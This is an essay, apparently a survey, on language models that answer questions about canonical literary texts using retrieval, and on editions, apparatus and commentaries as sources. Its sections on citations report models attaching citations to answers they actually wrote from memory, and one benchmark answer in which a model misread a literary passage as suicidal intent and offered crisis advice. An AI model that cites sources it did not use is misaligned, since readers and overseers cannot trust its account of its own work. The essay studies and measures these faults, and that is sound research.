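The objection is strong against retrieval that favours the most prominent scholarship, but much weaker against retrieval from a wide range of it. Even with a wide range of sources, a system that may state only what it can cite cannot support a reading that nobody has published. The teachers Whittle interviewed wanted students to find such readings, and one said that students often came up with "brilliant questions" when given the chance to speak.

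### When a popular reading has standing

Advocates of retrieval usually treat the popular reading as an error to correct. Two schools of literary theory give reasons to hesitate.

Reader-response critics locate meaning in what readers do with a text. In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), Stanley Fish describes leaving a list of linguists' names on a blackboard and telling his next class, which was studying seventeenth-century religious verse, that it was a poem. The students interpreted it, connecting "Jacobs" with Jacob's ladder and "Thorne" with the crown of thorns. Fish concluded that readers find what their training has prepared them to find, and that this training comes from an "interpretive community" with shared habits. Scholars form one such community, and on this view they have no neutral position from which to overrule other communities.

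Reception historians study how readers have understood a work over time. Hans Robert Jauss, who founded the approach in Germany in the late 1960s, argued that a work's meaning unfolds through the responses of successive audiences, each with its own expectations. His best-known example compares Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with *Fanny*, a novel by Flaubert's friend Ernest Feydeau. *Fanny* was more successful at first, but as readers got used to Flaubert's impersonal style, *Madame Bovary* became a classic and *Fanny* faded. A historian who knew only critics' present opinion would miss that change.

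By Jauss's standard, an answer should include popular readings. Many people who have never read the Book of Job know of "the patience of Job", a phrase from the King James translation of the Letter of James. The idea has shaped sermons and everyday speech for centuries. Retellings belong in an answer for a similar reason. In Patience Agbabi's *Telling Tales*, as Whittle describes it, the Pardoner becomes a motivational speaker in modern London. Readers who come to the Pardoner through her poem will see different things in him, even though Agbabi isn't offering a theory about what Chaucer meant.

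Some popular readings are still wrong. In Juliet's "wherefore art thou Romeo?", "wherefore" means "why", and she goes on to ask him to give up his name. Many people think she is asking where he is, a mistake that a dictionary can correct. The claim that Job never complained is also wrong, because in chapter 3 he curses the day he was born. Someone could still argue that the book teaches endurance, but they would have to explain chapter 3.

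Other readings have merely gone out of fashion. A. C. Bradley discussed Hamlet almost as if he were a real person with a life outside the play. Later critics mocked the habit, but nothing in the play refutes it. An answer that called Bradley's approach a mistake would present a change in critical taste as a discovery about the text.

The text of Frost's "The Road Not Taken" only partly supports the popular reading. The speaker's remark that the roads were equally worn counts against it, but its defenders can quote the ending, where he says that he took the road less travelled. Defenders have to explain the first passage, and critics who hear irony have to explain the second. An answer can quote both passages without presenting the two readings as equally strong.

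Fish might reply that even the plain meaning of a word depends on a community's conventions. That may be true, but the communities in these disputes share most of their conventions. Once shown the evidence, people who disagree about whether Romeo and Juliet are foolish or noble still agree about what "wherefore" meant in the 1590s. Fish also thought that readers can be wrong by the standards of their own community, so a reading can be corrected even under his theory.

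Hirsch distinguished a text's "meaning", which is what its author meant, from its "significance", which is its relation to later readers and their concerns. The distinction is useful even to people who reject his theory. "What does the Book of Job say about patience?" and "What has the patience of Job meant to Christians?" need different sources, and a sermon that would be poor evidence for the first could be excellent evidence for the second. A system that always ranks modern academic commentary above other sources will answer the first question even when the user asked the second.

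### What one confident answer costs

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model returning only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. They exclude cases where one sense is clearly correct, so correcting a misreading of "wherefore" doesn't count. They accept that a model must often pick one interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice takes away something that people needed.

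Gur-Arieh and colleagues take one example from a tutorial for a Khan Academy chatbot. Asked about the green light at the end of Daisy's dock in *The Great Gatsby*, the chatbot replied that the light "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". The researchers object that students lose the chance to interpret an open symbol for themselves. The "my" suggests that the chatbot was speaking as Gatsby, and the reply is sound as Gatsby's own view. But on the last page the narrator makes the light stand for a future that recedes before everyone, and a student who took Gatsby's explanation as the whole meaning would be unprepared for that.

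Teachers also give one-sided answers, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ in three ways. Models are cheap and always available, so one tendency affects a huge number of readers. People may treat a model's polished output as final, where they would treat a teacher's remark as something to think about. And when a court or another institution settles a meaning, people can usually identify who wrote the decision and follow a procedure to challenge it, but a chatbot's user can rarely do either.

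The effects can also outlast the conversation. If a model translates a deliberately ambiguous phrase with a single fixed meaning and later editions adopt the translation, readers may never learn that the phrase was open. Gadamer held that every translation is already an interpretation, so the problem is older than computers. Chaucer's narrator says only "I trowe" and offers two animals, a gelding and a mare, without choosing between them. A modern version that prints "eunuch or homosexual" omits the horses, and a system that retrieves only that version can't recover them.

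Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a conceptual argument with illustrations and don't measure how often the harm occurs. The harm could be small for a reader who goes on to open the book. It is more serious in religion, and they mention chatbots that answer as Muslim or Jewish authorities. Members of a tradition may have disagreed about a verse for centuries without splitting, and a single answer given in the tradition's name misrepresents it even if a respected scholar once gave that answer.

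### Several readings, each with a name

The obvious remedy is for the system to report several readings and say who holds each. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest showing interpretations side by side, with brief reasons and where they diverge, and adding a control that switches between a best guess and the alternatives. The control alone would do little for a reader who doesn't know a dispute exists, so what the system shows by default matters more.

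Razeghi sets out rules for such answers. Two readings count as distinct only if they differ in a conclusion that matters to the user, in their evidence, or in their assumptions, such as a religious tradition or a critical method. Each reading begins with a sentence or two stating those assumptions. Every claim has either a precise citation or a label showing that it is uncertain or goes beyond the source. The system also identifies the exact word or phrase that leaves the question open.

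An answer about "a geldyng or a mare" that followed these rules would start with the literal sense of the two words. It could then report that Walter Clyde Curry argued in 1919, from medieval medical writing, that the Pardoner was born a eunuch, and that Monica McAlpine argued in 1980 that he was homosexual. Richard Firth Green rejected both views in the 1980s and took him for a womaniser, because medieval writers could blame effeminacy on too much desire for women. Glenn Burger and Steven Kruger ask readers to imagine a society without modern sexual categories, where a one-word label may be the wrong kind of answer.

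This answers much of the sceptics' complaint. Each reading is presented as somebody's claim, with grounds a student can examine, and the standard gloss is no longer the only reading on offer. The student can also see why the "ioly wenche" matters, since Green's case depends on the boast being sincere and the others have to explain it away.

The remedy must name the critics behind each reading. Razeghi's literary example is a tool that gives a romantic, a political and a deconstructive reading of a Shakespeare sonnet. A model can produce all three on request, whether or not any critic has argued for them. In Whittle's experiment, ChatGPT answered a request for a queer and feminist perspective with loose connections and an invented line. A list of generated perspectives may look as varied as a list of scholars' arguments yet have no source outside the model.

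Attribution doesn't determine which readings belong on the list. Razeghi requires each reading to have support within what he calls an "artificial horizon", a visible written statement of the system's sources, assumptions and values. A scriptural assistant, for instance, would declare its denomination and commentaries, and let the user switch to another tradition for comparison. That is more honest than an unstated default. But someone still has to write the statement, and a school they leave out won't appear however well the system follows its rules. Popular readings raise the same problem. An answer about Frost should probably include the nonconformist reading, because many people hold it, and note the line that counts against it. An answer about Juliet should mention "where are you?" only to warn the reader against that misreading.

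The system also has to put the readings in some order. Razeghi would have it decline to rank them when the preference depends on contested values, but one reading must still appear first, and many users will read no further. Ordering by prominence would put the eunuch and homosexual readings first, which is what Whittle objected to. Putting the strongest argument first requires someone to judge the arguments, so lookup alone could not settle the matter. Date order is easy to check, but it puts recent work at the end and can suggest that each critic improved on the one before.

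Editors of printed commentaries face the same choices when they summarise a dispute. They decide which views to include and say which they prefer, under their own names, and other scholars criticise the result in reviews. A retrieval system could do the same by having a named specialist approve the list of readings for a disputed passage and state the rule for ordering them. Whittle's statement of responsibility would record who had done so. Specialists could not do this for every question a user might ask, but they could start with the small number of famous cruxes in the most-read texts.

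## Does the answer follow the source it cites?

A specialist might approve a careful list of readings for "The Road Not Taken", and a retrieval system might store it, but the student sees only the model's answer. If the model would have written the same answer without the list, the list didn't help the student. People who recommend retrieval assume that the model will use good sources once it has them. Experiments partly support that assumption but also give several reasons to doubt it.

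### Four separate failures

Suppose the collection contains a commentary arguing that Frost is gently mocking his speaker. Retrieval can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What happens with the commentary on Frost |
|---|---|
| Missed | The search doesn't fetch the commentary. |
| Ignored | The search fetches it, but the answer praises the nonconformist anyway. |
| Miscited | The answer praises the nonconformist and cites the commentary, which argues the opposite. |
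| Cited afterwards | The model writes from memory that Frost is mocking his speaker, then cites the commentary because it agrees. |

A reader who opens the commentary will notice a miscitation, but not a citation that was added after the answer was written, because the commentary does support the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the answer also depended on the document. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases such as a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then finds a document that agrees.

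The difference hardly matters in the Berlin example, but it could with Frost. A model that writes its answer first and searches for support later will do the same with the popular reading it learned in training, and there are plenty of study guides to cite for that reading.

### When the search misses the passage

Even systems built for scholars often miss passages. SPIRE's pool lacked more than half of the evidence that published papers cited, and Iwata's proposed measures seem partly aimed at this failure.

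Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, looked at what happens to the passages a search misses, using language models to find echoes of the King James Bible in Cormac McCarthy's novels. In one part of the system, a program paired passages that shared rare words or phrases, and models judged the pairs. In other parts, models read the novels for biblical style, or read a whole novel alongside much of the Bible. Together these methods recovered 62 of 115 allusions that critics had documented.

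Cameron then examined the misses. In about 94% of them, the matching program had never paired the McCarthy passage with any part of the Bible for a model to judge. In *The Road*, for example, a boy's "I am the one" echoes God's "I am that I am" in Exodus, but every word is so common that the program found nothing to match. In the remaining misses, the program had paired the passage with the wrong part of the Bible. Cameron found no case in which a model rejected the right pair.

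Better search would therefore help more than a better model on this task. The result may not carry over to commentary, though, because recognising an echo with both texts in view is easier than giving up a familiar interpretation.

Builders can sometimes avoid search by giving the model the whole book. Thai and Iyyer (2025, *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*) took 292 excerpts of published criticism on seven novels and removed a quotation from each. The models received the excerpt and the full novel and had to supply the missing quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 64.7% of the quotations, while an embedding search ranked the right one first only 4.5% of the time. A builder could also put a full commentary on *Hamlet* into a prompt, but a library of commentaries would not fit.

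### Reading the source or remembering it

To restore a quotation, a model has to work out what the critic is arguing, so the task is a fairly close test of whether it can follow commentary. On 40 of the excerpts, Gemini scored 62.5% and a human expert 55%, according to the results tables (the abstract gives the expert 50%). The expert was one of the two authors and took an average of 12 minutes per excerpt. The difference is only three quotations, so the model seems to have done about as well as one well-prepared reader.

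One error is more informative than the scores. A critic of *The Scarlet Letter* writes that Chillingworth belongs to melodrama, and refers to the moment he recognises Hester Prynne. Three leading models supplied a description of his lined face and uneven shoulders. The human expert considered that passage too, but chose the correct one, in which "a writhing horror" twists across his features, because it suited the word "melodrama". The models found a reasonable description of Chillingworth but missed the critic's point about him. An answer that cites a commentary on Frost could make the same mistake.

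The successes are harder to interpret because the models may have seen both the novels, which are all out of copyright, and the criticism in training. Thai and Iyyer tried to filter out excerpts that a model could complete from memory, but they couldn't be sure they had removed them all.

Cameron avoided this problem by testing models on allusions that no critic could have discussed. Minutes before the test, another language model wrote four passages in McCarthy's style, each with a deliberate allusion to the Bible. One reworked the verses in Matthew about falling sparrows and the numbered hairs of the head. Three models then read these passages along with six genuine ones and three imitations that had no biblical content.

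All three models found all four planted echoes, and GPT-5 also identified that the numbered hairs now belonged to the sparrows. On the imitations without an echo, the models made one false claim in nine answers, and GPT-5 marked it as uncertain. The hardest item came from a real novel. The clocks in *The Road* stop at 1:17, which may point to Revelation 1:17, and critics have discussed this at length. None of the models identified that source with confidence, although it should have been one of the easiest if they had been repeating criticism.

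The method rules out the possibility that the models were repeating remembered criticism of those four passages, but they still relied on their memory of the Bible, since the prompt didn't include it. The prompt also gave them something of a hint by asking for "literary or biblical allusions". The test is well designed, but 13 passages is a small sample, so it should be repeated on a larger scale.

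*The LALA Benchmark* reports weaker results on how closely models read. Eleven linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with ideal answers. Six contributors marked the responses of 17 models on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Fable 5 earned 72.3% of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%.

All the models together averaged 45.3% on logic, 35.1% on literary analysis, and 25.4% on a group of questions that included misleading premises and altered wording. These averages understate what the leading models can do, because they include several small models and two that were trained only to predict text and scored almost nothing.

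One question quotes Othello's "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, But I do love thee" and asks how the speech shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. He has none at this point in the play. The ideal answer states this and cites Samuel Johnson's note that "wretch" was a term of great tenderness. The models averaged 29% on this question. Most people remember Othello as the jealous husband, and the question is worded as if the speech showed that jealousy.

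Another question contained a passage of Kant with the word "genome" inserted, and the models averaged 50% on it. A third presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten as a chatbot's reply and asked how the change affected its meaning. Every model scored zero on that question, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice.

The models repeatedly missed altered wording and gave a familiar interpretation instead, but the LALA researchers don't count how often this happened. They could also see the models' names while marking, and only one human marked each answer.

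LALA tests models without retrieval, giving them only the question. Retrieving Johnson's note might have corrected the answer about Othello, or the model might have ignored the note and still answered in terms of jealousy. To find out whether a model follows its source, researchers have to give it one that contradicts what it learned in training.

### When the source contradicts the model

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, did this with 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each came with a sentence stating a wrong answer as fact. In one version the model saw the sentence before answering, and in another it first answered from memory and then received the sentence as a new, conflicting source. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. "Well-known" facts are about the subjects whose Wikipedia pages get the most visits.

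| Model | Sentence first, well-known facts | Own answer first, obscure facts | Own answer first, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

These results are mostly good for retrieval. When they see the source before answering, four of the five models nearly always follow it, even when it contradicts a fact they probably know. They follow it less often if they have already given an answer, and most of them are least likely to follow it on well-known subjects.

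The experiment didn't test whether interpretations behave like facts. If they do, the popular reading of Frost is a hard case. A model that had told a student the poem is about a nonconformist, and was then asked what critics think, would be in the situation where models most resist a source. A system would do better to search before it gives its first answer.

Instructions matter even more. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the sentence essentially every time when instructed to use only the document. When instructed to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. But in the tests reported in *Task Matters* (2025), models still used knowledge from training when the task required them to rely only on the supplied text. So a builder should tell the model to follow the commentary, then check whether it does.

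A model can also follow its sources too readily. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) cite the search engine that advised people in 2024 to put glue on pizza because it had retrieved a joke from a forum. They gave models the same factual question with four versions of the supporting information: correct, missing, wrong, and a mix of correct and wrong. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

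With one recent model, the methods that generally follow their sources scored between 64 and 72 when the information was correct, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. The overall score of such a method depends on π, the share of sources that are right:

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

where S(1) is its score on correct sources and S(0) its score on wrong ones. Take a method that scores 70 and −60. If nine sources in ten are right, it scores 57 overall, but if only half are right, it scores 5.

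Whether a model should defer to its sources therefore depends on the collection. In a closed corpus that specialists have checked, the builder wants the model to defer. On the open web, a model that defers could replace a critic's reading it remembers with a study guide's version it has just retrieved. π is also hard to define for a disputed line, because two commentaries can disagree and both be defensible. A builder could still estimate how many notes in the collection specialists would accept as fair statements of a position.

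### Citations attached after the answer

Citations can look sound even when the model ignored its sources. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured this by changing facts in the retrieved passages. For example, when the passages and the model's answer gave the same year, the researchers put a false year throughout the passages and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false year, and its memory if it repeated the original.

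Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. Among five versions of Qwen2.5, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. All six models were small by current standards, and the questions were factual, so the figures don't apply directly to a commercial chatbot discussing a poem.

In the four larger models, at least 89% of the answers from memory still included a citation, although the passages no longer contained the date given. Builders often use a second model to check whether citations support an answer, but here such a model did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory. For one system, it gave those answers a higher average support score (0.329) than the answers that had used the passages (0.214).

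The rates also depended on how far Abbas and colleagues moved the date. One model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the date was shifted by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it was shifted by 120 to 200 years. This is partly sensible, since a date that is far off deserves less trust.

In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave a better answer. It reported both the date in the passage and the date from its training, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. A student asking about a disputed line in *Hamlet* needs something close to this, with each view attributed by name.

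Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could change which passage a model cites. They copied four consecutive words from a model's sentence, added them to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which now ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", even though the article was still available.

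Across four sets of factual questions, the citation moved for between 2.9% and 14.8% of the claims. Three versions of the model with extra training that rewarded correct answers did no better overall. These results suggest that shared wording can decide which source the model cites, which in the *Hamlet* example would again favour study guides over the apparatus entry. However, the planted words do lend the passage a little support, so a moved citation doesn't prove that the model had never used the original source.

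These experiments isolate one fault at a time, but users of a finished product encounter all of them together. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval and found errors in 17% to 33% of the answers. The products have changed since, and legal questions differ from literary ones, so this range may not apply to current tools or to questions about literature.

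### A test with a reversed commentary

Researchers could adapt these methods to canonical texts, starting with a question of fact. They could swap the labels for the Second Quarto and the Folio in the Folger note on "sullied", then ask a model which early text prints "solid". A model that answered "the Folio" would be ignoring the altered note. A simple program could mark the answers.

An interpretation takes more work, because a specialist has to write the alternative. For Frost, the commentary would change while the question and the other retrieved pages stayed the same.

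| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Removed | No commentary |
| Original | A commentary arguing that Frost mocks his speaker |
| Reversed | A commentary of the same length and tone arguing that Frost admires him |
| Both | The original and the reversed commentary |

The specialist should paraphrase both commentaries under invented names. Otherwise, the model might recognise the original, and the reversed version would credit a real critic with a view they reject. The titles need to change too. Abbas and colleagues initially left the old facts in the passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from memory.

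The researchers would ask each question many times and calculate

effect = P(irony | original) − P(irony | reversed)

where P(irony) is the share of answers that present the ironic reading as the better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share is 90% with the original commentary and 30% with the reversed one. The effect is 60 percentage points, so the commentary is doing a good deal of work. If the shares are 90% and 85%, the answers hardly depend on it, even if every one of them cites it. The version with no commentary shows what the model would have said anyway. If it gives the ironic reading 85% of the time there, retrieval has added a citation but has barely changed the interpretation.

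As a further check, the specialist could adapt Cameron's planted allusions and write a commentary with an invented argument, for example that the poem is about a wood the speaker plans to sell for timber. No model will have learned that reading from critics, so a model that reports it almost certainly took it from the commentary.

A good answer shouldn't accept every commentary it receives. It might report that one commentator thinks Frost admires his speaker, then point out that the roads were worn "really about the same". That answer has used the reversed commentary properly without agreeing with it. Markers should therefore record separately which readings an answer reports, which it prefers and whom it credits, without knowing which version the model received. The test should also include some badly argued commentaries, because a model that adopted those as readily as the good ones would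 show a large effect in the formula but would be unreliable with any collection of uneven quality.

The researchers should repeat every test, giving the model the commentary only after it has given its own answer. A system that does well when it sees the commentary first could still fail the student who has already heard about the nonconformist.

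## Which edition and which commentary the system should use

In a test with a reversed commentary, a specialist has chosen the text and written the commentary before the test begins. The builders of a real system have to choose sources for every work in the collection, and the instruction to "use scholarly sources" doesn't specify which ones. They have to decide which edition supplies the text, which commentaries to include, from which dates, languages and schools, and how the system should answer when its sources disagree.

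### Where free texts come from

Builders often start with whatever they can download. All 710 Latin documents in SPIRE, the system with seven agents, come from The Latin Library, a free website run by William Carey of George Mason University. Carey says many of the texts began as scans of public-domain books. Others came from websites that have since disappeared, and contributors sent in most of the recent ones. When a text arrives without a named edition, Carey often can't identify which one it came from, so he tries to make it match an edition that is out of copyright. He warns that the texts are "not intended for research purposes nor as substitutes for critical editions".

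Pan and colleagues say that their annotators added the author, date and alternative titles to each work, but they don't mention the edition. An essay by SPIRE can therefore cite the exact section of a work by Cicero without anyone knowing whose edition the Latin follows.

The texts also contain errors. An undated review on MERLOT, a site that evaluates teaching materials, estimates one error per 200 words in some of Cicero's speeches, such as "dunn" for *dum* ("while"). At that rate, SPIRE's 1,000-token chunks would average two errors each if they hold about 400 Latin words. Carey corrects mistakes when readers report them, so the rate may now be lower. A few misspellings can make a keyword search miss a passage, though they hardly matter for a question about Cicero's politics.

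T. H. M. Gellar-Goad, who reviewed the site for the Society for Classical Studies in 2016, agreed with the Latinist Richard Tarrant that the missing apparatus was a more serious fault than the errors. Tarrant had warned that a beginner might suppose "there is a single text of Virgil or Cicero or Juvenal", independent of any editor. Gellar-Goad also defended the site, arguing that printed student editions seldom have an apparatus either and that a teacher can explain what is missing. A retrieval system comes without a teacher, so its builders would have to supply that explanation.

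The Perseus Digital Library, one of the sources for Humanitext, is easier to trace. *The Sixth Generation of the Perseus Digital Library* (Crane, Tauber and colleagues, 2024) explains that Perseus's first five versions used transcriptions of printed editions and reference works, marked up in TEI or its predecessor. The fifth version had 2,669 works in 3,776 editions and translations by November 2024. Its software can display textual notes, but many of the texts have none. *Creating a digital critical edition of a classical text with XML/TEI* (Lazzerini and Di Franco, 2026) classes both Perseus and The Latin Library as large databases rather than critical editions.

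A traceable text can still be older than it looks. In *Sophocles Ajax*, Blackwell (2026) traces his online Greek text to a file that Perseus made in 1988 from F. Storr's 1913 edition. A program that recorded only the date on the web page would label this 1913 text as 2026. Builders should store the date of the printed edition separately from the date of the file.

### What disappears with the apparatus

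In section 8 of the *Lucullus*, a dialogue about whether people can know anything, Cicero claims that his side is freer than its opponents because *integra nobis est iudicandi potestas*, "our power of judging is intact". Lazzerini and Di Franco list the variants. Two manuscripts have *disputandi*, "of arguing", instead of *iudicandi*. Another has *indicandi*, "of pointing out", which differs from *iudicandi* by one letter. Other manuscripts put the words in a different order.

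The editors' choice of *iudicandi* may well be right. But a model that receives only the edited sentence can't determine whether every manuscript agrees on a word or an editor had to choose it.

TEI has a standard way to record such a choice. An `<app>` element, short for apparatus, marks a place where the witnesses differ. Inside it, `<lem>` holds the reading that the editor prefers and each `<rdg>` holds another reading, with the manuscripts that have it. In its simplest form, the entry for this word would look like this:

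```xml
<app>
  <lem>iudicandi</lem>
  <rdg wit="#Magl #Par4">disputandi</rdg>
  <rdg wit="#Matr">indicandi</rdg>
  <rdg wit="#Pan">iudicanda</rdg>
</app>
```

Editors can place these entries inside the text, but that becomes unworkable when variants overlap. One manuscript of the *Lucullus* reverses *nobis est*, while another moves *est* after *iudicandi*, so both entries need to include *est*. The Italian project RETI, to which Lazzerini and Di Franco belong, numbers every word in the text and keeps the apparatus in a separate part of the file. Each entry gives the number of the first word it concerns and, if necessary, the last.

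This arrangement suits retrieval well. When a program cuts the text into chunks, it can collect every entry that concerns a word in the chunk and attach those entries in plain language. The record for this sentence might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Passage | Cicero, *Lucullus* 8 |
| Edition | Editor, year of printing, date of the digital file |
| Text | *quod integra nobis est iudicandi potestas* |
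| Variants | For *iudicandi* ("of judging"), two manuscripts have *disputandi* ("of arguing") and one has *indicandi* ("of pointing out") |

The program could embed only the text, so that the variants don't interfere with the search, and still give the model the whole record. It should also expand manuscript abbreviations such as "Par4".

The *Lucullus* survives in 74 witnesses, and a prompt that listed all their differences would make the important ones hard to find. RETI's editors label each variant in two ways. One label describes its place in the family tree of manuscripts, for example whether it distinguishes a main branch or occurs in only one copy. The other gives its probable cause, such as a confusion of letters or a deliberate correction. A builder could use these labels to include readings that separate the main branches and leave out a single scribe's slips.

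RETI has only two classical texts so far, the *Lucullus* and a Greek speech by Aelius Aristides. The Library of Digital Latin Texts also publishes critical editions as open TEI files. But for most works, a builder who wants machine-readable variants will have to get them from a printed page.

### An old commentary and a new one on *Ajax*

Copyright also limits the choice of commentary. For Sophocles' *Ajax*, R. C. Jebb's edition and commentary of 1896 is still a standard work, and anyone can use it freely, but A. F. Garvie's commentary of 1998 and P. J. Finglass's of 2011 are in copyright. A system restricted to free sources would therefore rely on scholarship from before the First World War.

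About halfway through the play, Ajax gives a speech, and his sailors take it to mean he has decided to live. They sing for joy and call on the god Pan to lead them in dances. In line 699, Jebb calls the dances "Nysian", the reading in the medieval manuscripts, after Nysa, the legendary mountain of the god Dionysus. In 1919, Bernard Grenfell and Arthur Hunt published a scrap of papyrus from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt, centuries older than those manuscripts, with part of the same song. The papyrus has "Mysian", after Mysia, a region near Troy. The two words differ by one letter in Greek.

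The older copy isn't necessarily right, because scribes in Egypt made mistakes too. But editors now have to choose between two readings, and some have printed "Mysian". Garvie and Finglass could weigh both, but Jebb wrote before "Mysian" was published. A system that quoted Jebb accurately would tell a student that the sailors are thinking of Dionysus's mountain, without mentioning the dispute. Storr's 1913 text and the digital copies derived from it have the same limitation.

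Other parts of an old commentary last better. Near line 222, the manuscripts disagree about the word that calls Ajax "fiery". *Optical Character Recognition of 19th Century Classical Commentaries* (Romanello, Najem-Meyer and Robertson, 2021) reproduces a page of Lewis Campbell's 1881 commentary that discusses the readings *aithonos* and *aithopos*. Campbell thinks *aithopos* can be defended but prefers *aithonos* because it expresses character directly and has more manuscript authority.

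A reader today can judge the first reason as well as Campbell's readers could. The second depends on which manuscripts he knew and how he thought they were related, and scholars have since examined many more of them. Cambridge University Press (2011) promotes Finglass's edition partly by saying that its text and apparatus draw on advances in the understanding of Sophocles' manuscripts. Campbell may still be right about the word, but a system shouldn't repeat his claim about the manuscripts as if it described the current evidence.

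A date beside each note would help, but most readers don't know what scholars have discovered since 1881. They also need a warning on each note that later evidence affects.

### From a scanned page to a linked note

Even a free commentary has to be converted from page images into text before the system can use it. The Ajax Multi-Commentary project in Switzerland has done this for 17 commentaries on the play. The oldest dates from 1835 and the newest from 2011, and the commentators wrote in five languages: Latin, English, German, Italian and French. A typical page has Greek verse at the top, an apparatus below it and notes in two columns at the bottom, with Greek and a modern language mixed in the same line.

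Romanello and colleagues' tests of 2021 show how hard such pages were to scan. The best two programs got 7% and 8% of characters wrong overall. Both got 13% wrong in the page and line numbers, although the rate varied widely. If each digit had an independent 13% chance of error, a three-digit line number would come out right with probability

0.87^3 ≈ 0.66

so about one note in three would point to the wrong line.

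Scanning has improved since then. In *Structure-Aware Text Recognition for Ancient Greek Critical Editions*, Angleraud, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which reads images and writes text, on artificial page images and then on real scans. Its median error rate on real pages was 1.0% of characters, which is still about one wrong character every 15 words. The training also left out the footers, which list variants from other manuscripts and are the part a student of variants needs most. The team masked them on the artificial pages, noting that these variants come under different copyright rules in several countries, including France and Germany.

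Newer models also make a different kind of mistake when a text contains unexpected characters. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, printed Greek text with altered characters and asked seven systems to transcribe exactly what was on the page. The error rates of two traditional programs rose by 2.8 and 6.1 percentage points, while those of five vision-language models rose by 12.6 to 42.5 points. The models may have replaced strange words with plausible ones, or they may just find unfamiliar sequences of letters harder to read.

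If the first explanation is right, these models are poorly suited to scanning an apparatus, which records words that differ slightly from the expected ones. A traditional program that misreads "Mysian" will often produce a non-word that a proofreader notices. A language model could turn it into "Nysian", a real word that fits the line. Karamolegkou and colleagues didn't test this case, but they warn that such substitutions could enter digital editions and search indexes unnoticed, and they recommend human review where accuracy matters.

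After scanning, the project has to connect each note to the words it explains. Pletcher, Najem-Meyer and Romanello (2024) report in *The Ajax Multi-Commentary* that this was the only step they still did entirely by hand. Commentators usually identify the words by a line number and a few letters of Greek, and scanning errors cluster there. Abbreviations, such as "Ph." for Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, cause further trouble. Abbreviated names made up 47% of the names in the project's test, but only 1.4% of those its program linked to the right person or work.

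This manual work makes the commentaries much easier to compare. A reader who selects a word in *Ajax* sees every linked note on it beside an image of the original page, and can use the image to check the scan. The reader can also change the Greek text and see which reading a note was based on. A retrieval system could use the same links to collect every note on line 699. The sixth version of Perseus can also link a note to a single word, whereas the fourth linked it only to a numbered passage.

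### What it means for one text to refer to another

Better scanning won't remove all the difficulty. Ikko Tanaka, one of the builders of Humanitext, found that deciding what a link should connect was as hard as making it. Humanitext's account of his talk in February 2026 lists four problems he ran into while building a tool for reading the classics.

A commentator may explain one word, a whole speech or the entire play, so a system that attaches every note to a line will misplace the broader ones. The text also varies between editions. If an edition prints "Mysian", a note on "Nysian" has no matching word to attach to, but readers of that edition still need the note to understand the dispute over the reading.

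Ancient running commentaries often discuss a passage without identifying it, so someone has to work out which passage is meant. Modern scholars also refer to one another. If a commentator rejects Jebb's explanation of a line in Sophocles, linking the comment only to that line would lose the disagreement with Jebb.

Tanaka would let several interpretations of a reference coexist in a network that readers can explore, instead of recording each reference as a single one-way link. His colleague Naoya Iwata proposes three layers for such a system: the texts in TEI, the references between them, and a knowledge graph for reasoning about both. With separate layers, a scholar could dispute a reference without altering the text.

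Each passage also needs a label that identifies it as original text or commentary. The two experts who graded SPIRE's answers noticed that searching a network of linked concepts could lead to a later commentator instead of the original work.

### Four rules for choosing

Even if the builders have scanned the commentaries, linked the notes and obtained permission to use them all, a famous line may have more notes than an answer can discuss. Four simple rules for choosing among the notes would produce different answers.

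The first option is to use the newest edition or commentary. This favours recent evidence, so the system would choose Finglass over Jebb and bring in the papyrus. It suits questions about which words Sophocles wrote, provided the system goes by the date of the scholarship and not of the computer file. It suits interpretation less well, since newer criticism isn't necessarily more perceptive. It also helps little when the collection is limited to free works, because the newest of them may still be old. Romanello and colleagues tested their programs on five out-of-copyright nineteenth-century commentaries, the newest three of which are Jebb's (1896), Wecklein's (1894) and Campbell's (1881).

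Choosing the most cited commentary favours works that many scholars have found useful, which protects the reader from an eccentric new one. It also favours old books and probably books in English. Citation counts include scholars who cite a commentary only to disagree with it, so Jebb's commentary could rise in the ranking with every article that corrected it, unless the system recorded why each article cited it.

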